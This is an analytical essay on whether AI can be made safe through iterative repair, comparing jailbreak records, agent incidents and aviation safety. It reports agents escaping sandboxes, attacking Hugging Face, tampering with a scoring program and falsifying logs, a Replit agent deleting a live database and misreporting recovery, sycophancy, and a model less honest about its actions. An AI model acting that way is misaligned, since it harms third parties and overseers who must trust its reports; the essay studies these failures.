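Jailbreaks have persisted through years of work by well-funded companies, which is a problem for the view that repeated testing and repair will make AI safe. Supporters of that view can point to the 40-fold rise in effort and to Anthropic's repair, which took less than three weeks. They can also cite Fable 5's biology classifier, which Anthropic deliberately launched with very broad restrictions. Anthropic then spent several weeks consulting experts and rewriting the classifier's rules to let more harmless requests through. Waiting until the classifier was more precise would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Starting strict and loosening later is a cautious way to iterate, but in this case it led to unnecessary refusals for users.

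Seven hours of expert work would put off most people who ask a chatbot for something dangerous on impulse, but it is a single working day for a criminal group or an intelligence agency. Only the first attacker has to do that work, because others can copy the jailbreak, as AISI's expert did with the system that took 10 minutes, until the developer notices and fixes the fault.

The 99% figure for Anthropic's new classifier has a similar limitation. It describes one technique that the company already knew about, and the classifier may do little against the next one. Attackers can study the fix and look for another weakness, unlike the weather that wears on a repaired aircraft part.

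AISI has a more modest aim for safeguards. The cost of building a model with a given capability has fallen quickly, so somebody will eventually offer that capability without good protection. Strong safeguards on the leading models delay this, giving defenders time to fix software and governments time to prepare. The evidence supports this aim well, but it supports a confident prediction of control much less, because nobody has shown that the effort a jailbreak takes will keep rising faster than the damage it could do.

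### Whether the failures carry over to another design

LeCun expected LLMs to have this weakness. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he acknowledged that users can jailbreak them and that they are hard to constrain completely through fine-tuning alone, according to the Chinese outlet 金融界. The Korean outlet iNews24 reported that he also said something more reassuring at the event, that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are compatible if he meant that fine-tuning makes dangerous answers rarer but doesn't rule them out.

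He said that objective-driven systems could instead check their safety limits before acting. He admitted this wouldn't be simple, but he considered it a problem that engineers could solve. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* quotes his reasoning that nobody can make sure a system will act safely unless the system can predict the consequences of its own actions.

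Some jailbreaks would have no equivalent in such a system, because a user can't talk it out of a guardrail that is separate from the user's instructions. If a robot's arm has a speed limit and a sensor measures its speed, no story about why it should move faster will change the reading.

But LLM developers already use something like a separate guardrail. Fable 5's classifiers are separate from the model, the user can't edit them, and they can block an answer before it reaches the user. They seem to work much better than trained refusals alone, which supports LeCun's preference for a separate check. They still make mistakes, because they learned from examples what a dangerous request looks like. LeCun's guardrails would also depend on learned parts, so an attacker who couldn't change the guardrail could try to cause errors in the perception module or the world model. Planners already run into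 their models' errors by accident, and an attacker would search for them deliberately.

LeCun can answer that his guardrails would assess predicted consequences, whereas a classifier assesses text. That is an advantage when the system can observe the danger directly, as when a robot is about to hit somebody, but it helps much less when the harm depends on what a person does with information. A list of vulnerabilities lets one reader repair a system and another attack it. Anthropic separates legitimate from harmful work in its high-risk category by asking who is doing the work and with what authorisation. To apply a guardrail against helping criminals, LeCun's system would have to predict what a stranger will later do with the list. It would probably have difficulty with many of the same requests as Fable 5's classifiers.

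Open release raises a further problem, because LeCun wants future platforms to be open. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers of AI so that governments would ban open models. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has never advocated such a ban. LeCun calls his guardrails immutable, but anyone who downloads an open objective-driven system could delete the guardrail term or set its weight to zero. The system might then obey that person, its new operator, perfectly, so this would be misuse of a controllable system. No architecture can prevent such misuse if users are free to modify the system.

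LeCun's position can be read as a conditional claim that advanced AI will be controllable if developers adopt his design. The jailbreak record doesn't contradict that claim. But being right about the weakness of LLMs doesn't show that his alternative would be stronger. Nobody has yet tested the guardrails of a capable objective-driven system against determined attackers, and the experience with classifiers gives some reason to expect that attackers would find gaps.

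The record is much stronger evidence against the unconditional claim that advanced AI will be under control. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model, and Anthropic rates it above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Safeguards are the main barrier between the public and those abilities, and Anthropic expects people to get past them in some cases.

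LeCun told his audience in Seoul that current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, iNews24 reports. That may be so, but a jailbroken model could help somebody shut down a hospital's computers without being able to control humanity. The unconditional claim is true only if his design replaces LLMs before a jailbreak can do catastrophic harm, or if the safeguards around LLMs hold until they are replaced. If replacing them takes many years, he will be relying until then on the kind of safety he considers inadequate.

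## Incidents in testing and deployment, and two ways to read them

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had jailbroken the agents or told them to attack, and their instructions didn't allow it. Bengio saw the attack as a warning about where AI development is heading, while LeCun blamed the people who had built the sandboxes.

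### Faults of behaviour, faults of containment and misuse

Here, an incident is an action by an AI system that its operators did not intend and that affected, or could easily have affected, people or computers outside a test. Most of the cheating that METR and AISI counted doesn't qualify, because it only spoiled a score.

A fault of behaviour occurs when the system does something its instructions, or any sensible reading of them, rule out. A fault of containment occurs when a restriction outside the system, such as a sandbox or a set of access permissions, is missing or fails to stop an action. Misuse occurs when a person deliberately gets the system to do harm.

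One incident can involve more than one of these. We can separate them by asking whether fixing one thing alone would have prevented the incident. Suppose an agent is told to attack a practice server but attacks a hospital's server instead. A working sandbox would have stopped it, so containment was at fault. An agent that followed its instructions would have left the hospital alone even without a sandbox, so behaviour was at fault too. But if an engineer had mistakenly put the hospital's address in the instructions, the agent would have done as it was told, and the fault would lie with the engineer and the sandbox.

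Sorting a real case this way takes a lot of information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded or deceived people, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

### Four cases before 2026

In February 2023, Microsoft gave some users access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on an OpenAI model. In long conversations, the chatbot insulted and threatened people, and it told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. This was a fault in the chatbot's behaviour. Some users had provoked it on purpose, but the columnist had not asked it to say that it loved him.

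In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. The updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI traced this partly to a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was also a fault of behaviour, and it is close to specification gaming, because people also give a thumbs-up to answers that aren't good for them.

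Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025 and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed instructions it had recently added, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI had not intended the result, so this was a fault of behaviour, though the wording of the instructions helped to cause it. Some users also goaded Grok into writing worse things, which was misuse.

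The same month, a programming agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur who was trying it out. He had told it to make no changes without his permission. It also told him, wrongly, that he couldn't get the data back. The agent's behaviour was at fault because it broke an explicit instruction, but so was its containment, because it should not have been able to delete a live database. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones. This was a quick fix for the containment, but Replit had no comparable way to guarantee that the agent would follow the next instruction.

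### What OpenAI asked its agents to do

OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. In each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI later let three researchers from outside AI safety organisations investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified vulnerability, and warned that it would fail if it did anything else.

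From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no internet access. OpenAI writes in its technical report that it had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products, to learn the models' full abilities. It also left out the standing instructions its products use and the automatic review of an agent's actions. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

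Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Of the tasks that the agents later discussed among themselves, 93% came from those 198.

### How the attack grew

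On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a message where other agents could see it, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had exchanged over 1,000 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work and appointed coordinators. To learn something useful for the others, some agents took risks that were likely to make them fail their own tasks.

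The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They then spent most of their effort trying to evade this check, for instance by tampering with the scoring program or the records of their own actions. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. An agent could have got full marks by handing in the flag it already had, so the attack that followed gained the agents nothing, even in score.

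Agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face accounts on 10 July and broke into the company's systems the next day. About 700 agents took part. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% took part. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

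Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Other agents meanwhile attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had gained full administrator access to a group of its research computers.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was aimed more at learning how the scoring program worked than at stealing answers. They examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Agents could have several motives, but the main one was understanding the scoring program for about 60% of them and finding solutions or records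 for about 30%. OpenAI's own account puts more weight on agents looking up solutions. The difference is small, since the agents were trying to cheat on a test either way.

The agents also knew they were overstepping their instructions. The researchers found no case in which an agent decided that hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

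A few agents held back. One called the attack malicious and took no part. Another asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and a third refused because it considered the email social engineering (tricking people to get access). The agents that set this limit were already using computers they had broken into. In about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

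At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false entries. The false entries the researchers found were small trials, and the agents' reasoning behind them concerned the scoring program. Agents very rarely wrote about hiding from people. That is mildly reassuring, but a record falsified to fool a program would also fool a person who relied on it.

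### How people found out

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its monitoring system, an LLM-based tool for sorting security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack run from start to finish by AI agents. The company had reported the attack to the police and other agencies, but it did not know whose AI agents were responsible. It guessed that somebody was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one.

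The company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. The attackers did not face this obstacle because OpenAI had turned off the equivalent safeguards for them.

OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face locked the agents out. The company connected the two events the next day and made its involvement public on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports from OpenAI's presentation at a security conference that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

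Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised that there had been plenty of earlier signs. Agents in training runs had left each other messages since 12 May and had reached the internet by 26 May, and an OpenAI team had noticed both. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responding staff traced to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the message board, and resumed the tests three days later. The managers in charge of the response had not understood that agents were communicating.

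### Why OpenAI thinks it happened

OpenAI names four patterns in the models' behaviour: cheating to score well, continuing with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from one another. It found that unauthorised messages between agents and attempts to probe the computing environment both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training had rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI suspects that the messages began because it trains some models to work in teams, and they carried the habit over to tasks where they were supposed to work alone.

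OpenAI also blames missing safeguards. When it later repeated the test with the instructions and supporting software that ChatGPT uses, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

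These explanations come from OpenAI, and outsiders have only partly checked them. The company let Wijk and colleagues study the period from 26 June to 13 July, and they concentrated on the final week. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives only that week as the scope. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so they could not test either half of OpenAI's explanation. They spent six days on site and took no payment, but OpenAI could redact confidential information. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They warn that it may have described the agents too favourably.

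By the scheme above, the attack involved faults of behaviour and containment, but not misuse. The agents broke rules they had read and understood, the sandboxes failed to contain them, and no person wanted Hugging Face attacked. According to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026), OpenAI itself concluded that alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) had failed as much as security.

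### Other incidents of 2026

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests had been set up wrongly and that malicious software from Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Containment clearly failed, but whether the models also misbehaved depends on what they could tell about their surroundings. A model that mistakes a real company for part of the exercise hasn't knowingly broken its instructions, whereas OpenAI's agents did.

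AISI reviewed 122 runs of a cybersecurity test and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, or about 8%. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, so the Hugging Face attack was not the product of one unusual model.

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past the controls on its network access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped the run. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The September case again combined the two faults, on a much smaller scale, and came after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation and monitoring.

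Most of the 2026 cases happened in tests or training, not in customer products. Some of the tests, including the Hugging Face one, ran with safeguards off, so the rate of bad behaviour in those tests is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. But the organisations the agents broke into were real. Developers also have good reasons to test a new model without its safeguards, since otherwise they can't tell what the safeguards have to stop. This means they run the model with the fewest restrictions at the stage when they know least about it.

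### LeCun, Dignum and the Noema essay

LeCun discussed these incidents in an interview with Fortune on 1 October 2026. Constantin (2026), reporting on the interview for The Next Web in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, quotes him as saying the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes meant to confine them. He called the incidents "totally preventable", thought that many AI laboratories lacked a basic grasp of cybersecurity, and had "zero concerns" about rogue AI.

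People close to the Hugging Face attack have supported part of this. OpenAI said early on that the models had acted without malice and were trying to solve the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious as it explored what it could do.

In a LinkedIn post that The Indian Express reported, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, objected to calling an agent reckless when a company had designed it, deployed it and failed to contain it. She argues that software has no purposes apart from the specification, incentives and tests that its developers chose. In her view, if it deceives people, that isn't evidence of a will in the software but evidence about the developer's safety case, which is the structured argument and evidence that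 a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Dignum cares about the wording because it affects which remedies people seek. People who say that a model "wants" or "chooses" something tend to look to alignment research for the solution and to treat incidents as an unavoidable part of building a new kind of intelligence. People who focus on the company ask for mandatory incident reporting and testing before release, liability for foreseeable harm, and conditions that a company must meet before releasing autonomous systems.

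*The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026), an essay in the magazine Noema, makes a philosophical argument for a similar conclusion. Ken Archer, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, wrote it with Nobel Suhendra. The essay argues that the idea of rogue AI contradicts itself, because it imagines a machine with fully general intelligence that still can't see when carrying out a command literally has become absurd. A person whose plan keeps failing can ask whether the plan makes sense, but on this view an LLM only continues a story that its context has started. The essay concludes that the attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of AI's generality and that the models had not gone rogue.

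### Bengio's reading

Bengio called the attack "deeply concerning" on LinkedIn. He wrote that controlled tests had shown for months that AI agents would cheat and deceive in pursuit of goals nobody intended, and that this real case should be a wake-up call. He expects more autonomous cyberattacks and other dangerous incidents if AI development stays on its present course, and he wants people to prevent them instead of cleaning up afterwards.

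In January 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that his latest research pointed to a technical solution to the biggest risks, and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". So he and LeCun both expect that someone can build safe advanced AI. They disagree about whether agents like the ones OpenAI was testing already show a dangerous kind of behaviour, or whether the engineering around them was just careless.

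### Whether the agents did as they had been asked

Taken literally, LeCun's statement is wrong about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked the agents to use one vulnerability in one program, but they attacked another company. They had read the rule, and many repeated it in their reasoning before breaking it.

LeCun's remark also seems to conflict with his view that a prompt is a very weak specification. If he is right, nobody should expect an LLM agent to do exactly what it is asked.

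He may have meant, more loosely, that the agents were pursuing the goal people had given them, which was to pass the test. The evidence fits this reading much better. But on this reading, giving the agents a goal did not ensure that they would respect its limits. The designers in Russell's coffee robot example forget to say that the robot shouldn't disable people, whereas OpenAI had written down the relevant rule, and it still made little difference to most of the agents that found the message board.

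"Asked" might also refer to training. OpenAI's training had rewarded some probing and cheating, so in a sense the agents did what they were trained to do. That would make the attack a case of reward hacking, and a more serious one than LeCun's phrase suggests. If developers can't tell what behavior their training rewards, they can't rely on the resulting model, however faithfully it follows that training.

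Even the looser reading doesn't cover everything. Of the 100 agents the researchers examined, 25 joined partly because another agent had assigned them work and 21 partly to help their peers. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent paused because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure. Without anyone at OpenAI asking for it, another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

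LeCun's denial that the agents had rebelled is better supported. Wijk and colleagues found agents trying to beat a scoring program, and their account shows no sign that the agents wanted to rule anybody. This supports the argument LeCun and Zador have made since 2019, that intelligence doesn't bring a drive to dominate, but also Russell's reply, that a machine with an ordinary goal may seek power as a means to it. In 66 of the 100 cases, the agents' reasoning showed a broader interest in gaining credentials or control of shared computers. Nobody had carefully checked that count. The test was also about breaking into computers, so agents with a different kind of task might have behaved differently.

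The transcripts are harder to reconcile with the Noema essay. Many of the agents stopped to ask whether the attack was ethical or in scope, and a few then withdrew. Archer could answer that writing such a question is not the same as seriously doubting a plan, and that most of the agents went on with the attack. That may well be true, but an agent that can break into 41 servers and can't step back from its plan is dangerous whether or not it should be called "rogue."

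Dignum's argument holds despite these objections because it concerns who should answer for the harm. OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite, but the owner still needs to know whether the dog bites. Studying the agents' reasoning can tell a company what to fix without excusing the company, and Dignum herself wants both kinds of remedy pursued together. Her last point is still a useful check on LeCun's critics. She calls it a failure of governance in itself when companies present such incidents as unfortunate side effects of progress, since that makes a business decision seem inevitable.

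### Whether better containment would have been enough

There is a strong case that the Hugging Face attack was preventable. OpenAI had two months of warnings. It could have stopped the run on 27 June, or kept the tests suspended after 5 July until somebody understood what the agents had been doing. It had working monitors and did not turn them on. The agents set up their first message board in May using access OpenAI had given them, without exploiting any flaw. This fits LeCun's description of a leaky sandbox quite well. These are all ordinary security failures, and OpenAI has since announced remedies for most of them. It now requires monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least this capable use tools.

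"Totally" goes too far. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and nobody knew about some of the flaws the agents later used. Good engineers can reduce unknown flaws but not eliminate them. OpenAI's claim about its monitors may also partly reflect hindsight, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

These tests involve so many runs that even a rare sandbox failure matters. If a sandbox contains an agent in 99.99% of runs, the chance that at least one agent gets out in 20,000 independent runs is about 86%. The runs in July were not independent, because an agent that found a way out could tell hundreds of others.

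On paper, OpenAI's most effective remedy was changing the model's instructions and supporting software rather than improving the sandbox. These changes produced the 100-fold drop, partly by altering what the model tries to do. That is good news for anybody who wants safer products soon, but it also shows how much these models' behaviour depends on their surroundings. A 100-fold drop still leaves some risk. If one run in 10 would otherwise lead to an attempted break-in, one in 1,000 still would, and 20,000 runs would produce about 20 attempts for the sandbox to stop.

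LeCun is right that better containment would probably have prevented this attack, and Bengio is right that the agents' behaviour was itself a problem. They disagree about whether containment can keep up as agents get better at finding flaws. If LeCun is right about this, serious incidents should become rarer once laboratories learn basic cybersecurity, even as agents become more capable. Bengio expects them to become more common. A few months of incidents can't settle this, particularly as companies have only recently started looking for such cases and reporting them.

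### Systems that are safe only inside a sandbox

A sandbox restricts a system from outside. A perfect sandbox would make any system safe to run, even one that constantly tried to escape, but it would not make that system controllable by design. If OpenAI's agents were safe only as long as their sandboxes held, they were merely contained, and LeCun's explanation of the attack implies as much.

This isn't a problem for his view of LLMs, because he has said for years that they are not controllable. He can fairly say that the agents were built on an uncontrollable technology and escaped from bad sandboxes, and that neither fact counts against objective-driven AI. But he can't also use the incidents as evidence that there is nothing to worry about, because companies are building agents out of LLMs now, and if his explanation is right, the sandbox is their main safeguard.

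LeCun had already relied on sandboxes in 2023, when he said that people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes and virtual environments, according to Fortune's *Meta’s chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023). He treated the sandbox as a place where developers could find out, at no risk, whether a system is safe. OpenAI was running this kind of test in July 2026 when its agents got out, so the test itself caused the harm. Nobody had given the agents unlimited power, and the damage was limited. But sandbox testing is a precaution only if the sandbox can contain the system, and developers run the test partly because they don't yet know how capable the system is.

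The off switch, which LeCun mentioned to the BBC in 2023, has a similar weakness. It worked in July, in that Hugging Face could lock the agents out and OpenAI could stop the runs. But for nearly two weeks OpenAI did not know it had a reason to stop them. If the agents' attempts to falsify their own records had succeeded on a larger scale, the delay would have been longer. An operator can correct or stop a system in time only with reliable evidence of what it is doing.

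Sandboxes also become less useful once a system leaves the laboratory. A company testing an agent can cut it off from the internet completely, though this makes some tasks harder to set up. Customers buy agents to read email, change code or manage databases, which an agent can't do in a sealed environment. Replit's agent needed database access to be useful. Replit could keep it away from the live database during development, but at some point a customer will want an agent to change the live database too, and whether the agent deletes anything will then depend on how it behaves.

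## Whether AI can be made safe step by step, as aircraft were

LeCun expects AI to become safe the same way jets did. Engineers had to let people fly in jets before they knew everything that could go wrong, because an airliner is useful only if it flies, and some early jets crashed. A database agent is likewise useful only outside a sealed sandbox.

### The argument from turbojets

In his 2023 interview with TIME, LeCun said that people like Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, imagine somebody turning on a slightly faulty superintelligence that immediately escapes. He compared this to building the first transatlantic jet, skipping the tests and putting a thousand people on board. He said that nobody would do that, and that it took decades of careful engineering to make airliners "super safe". TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands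 of passengers.

LeCun described the procedure in social media posts that year: developers make a prototype, try it on a small scale, release it to a few users, fix the problems, and only then release it widely, at which point governments regulate it. He wrote that nobody simply "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets, because engineers make them reliable by refining them continually. He also compared today's arguments about AI safety to arguments about airliner safety in 1890, before anyone had a design that could fly.

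The comparison with 1890 is hard to reconcile with his 2025 estimate that AI is about as likely to do something dangerous as the next jetliner is to blow up. Somebody in 1890 might reasonably have expected engineers to work hard on safety, but could not have predicted the accident rate of modern aircraft.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the argument a stronger form in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, and they want to limit what a model has the power to do rather than rely on anyone making it trustworthy. Their methods come mostly from older kinds of engineering. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a harmless state, and a circuit breaker shuts a system down when a measurement passes a set threshold. Designers can also duplicate critical parts, give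 an agent only the access it needs, and make its actions reversible.

Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, complains that people treat AI as a whole system when it is one component of a system. He advises them to "stop waiting for AI to be safe" and build safe systems instead. An airliner can land after an engine fails, so its passengers' safety doesn't depend on a perfect engine.

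Narayanan and Kapoor also think companies have a commercial incentive to control AI, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and that regulation can correct the market where that incentive is too weak. Steamboat, meatpacking and early aviation companies cut corners on safety until governments made them bear the cost. More recently, Waymo took a cautious approach to self-driving cars and now leads the field, while Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and had to shut down. The self-driving example is probably their best evidence, because it involves AI systems that can kill people.

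They acknowledge that their argument could fail if competition over AI is fiercer than in other industries, or if a single obscure user loses control of an agent and causes a catastrophe. They leave out military AI.

### How flying became safe

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in May 1952. Within two years, three Comets had broken up in the air, killing 99 people. After the second crash, in January 1954, the airline stopped flying them. De Havilland made dozens of changes to address possible causes without knowing the real one, and flights resumed in March, about two weeks before the third Comet broke up.

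Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to imitate flights. The cabin split after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressurisation had fatigued the metal, and cracks had spread from the corners of openings in the cabin. A redesigned Comet entered service in 1958, and other manufacturers could use the published findings.

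Governments built institutions to support this work. Many countries have accident investigators, independent of the manufacturer and the regulator, whose job is to find causes rather than assign liability. Airlines have to report accidents and serious incidents. Flight recorders preserve evidence even if everybody on board dies. A regulator must certify each type of airliner before it carries passengers, and can later ground all aircraft of that type.

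Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, gives figures for aviation safety in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025). Modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100, which is equivalent to halving every seven and a half years.

Testing alone could not have made airliners as safe as they are. Certification rules require that a failure which would destroy an airliner be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95% confidence by flying alone, a manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night more than 300 years. Engineers instead test each part, work out how the parts can fail together, and calculate the risk. They can do this because they understand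 how an aircraft works much better than anyone understands a large neural network.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a certified automatic system can fail, and can fail again after a warning. The aircraft had software that pushed its nose down if it seemed to be climbing too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time and wasn't described in the pilots' manual. In October 2018, a faulty reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight, which crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

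The US regulator told airlines to remind pilots of an existing procedure while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the regulator estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it still let the aircraft fly. In March 2019, the same software brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China grounded the 737 MAX the next day and many other countries followed, with the United States among the last. The aircraft did not carry passengers again in the US until the end of 2020.

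In both the Comet and the 737 MAX cases, people had a serious warning and let the aircraft fly before they had fixed the cause. So repeated repair does not make a technology safe by itself. In aviation, it worked when five conditions held:

1. Society could survive each failure.
2. People noticed the failure.
3. Engineers explained it and fixed it before they increased the scale again.
4. The product behaved in tests as it did in use.
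5. Somebody outside the company could ground it.

### Whether people notice and explain AI failures

So far, AI has met the condition that failures be survivable. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was serious, but the company locked the agents out and carried on. Yudkowsky's objection is about whether later failures will be survivable.

AI failures are much harder to notice than crashes. An airliner that doesn't arrive is missed within hours, but OpenAI's security alert about the July attack came 11 days after the agents had started passing messages. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the product failed, whereas researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor, who draw this contrast, expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media, so repair will probably work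 better for a robot arm than for a chatbot that gives slightly bad advice to millions of people.

AI developers have two advantages over aircraft engineers. They can update every copy of a model they host at once, whereas aircraft have to be called in individually for new parts. They can also replay a recorded failure with new safeguards in place, as OpenAI did with the July attack to test its monitors. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox.

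Failures are harder to explain in AI than in aircraft. The Comet's investigators found a crack that anybody could look at. OpenAI's explanation of the July failure depends partly on what its training had rewarded, which the outside investigators had no permission to examine.

### Whether the fixes of July prevented the incident of September

By 19 August, OpenAI had added stronger isolation, tighter limits on network access and continuous security testing, and had removed shared services that agents might exploit, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported. Classifiers inspected the model's internal activity at every token and were meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff couldn't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to pause the work. Monitoring added about 20% to the computing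 needed to run the models it covered.

A model in training still reached the internet a month later, on 20 September. The July agents had used a previously unknown software flaw, while the September model used a mistake in how OpenAI had configured its network, but the containment fixes still failed at their main purpose, which was to keep models off the internet. Help Net Security had reported that many jobs would stay paused until OpenAI moved them to more secure environments, so a training run active in September should have been among the better protected.

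The detection fixes worked much better. The Tribune reports that the monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, detection had taken OpenAI 11 days. After the September breach, the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October.

The aircraft comparison fits quite well. Aircraft engineers expect parts to fail, so they add warnings and backups to keep one failure from becoming a disaster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise concludes that nobody should rely on sandboxes alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out, to find the gaps first. It has also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of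 the order, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家, which cited OpenAI's post.

The comparison with aircraft fits less well on timing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, on 3 September, less than two months after the July attack and before the September breach showed that the containment still had gaps. The redesigned Comet took four years to return to service, and the 737 MAX took 20 months. Nobody died in the AI incidents, so it would be unreasonable to expect equally long delays, but a company that releases a new model every few months has little time to find out whether its last repair worked.

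A new model can also lose a safety fix made to an earlier one. An aircraft wing stays strong once it has been strengthened, but developers create each new LLM partly by further training, which can change any of its behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview about one example, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned as the successor to Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said in the interview that the new model was less honest than Astra about which actions it had taken, and more inclined to press on with a task without asking permission. OpenAI found this in internal tests and did not release the model, which is how LeCun says the process should work.

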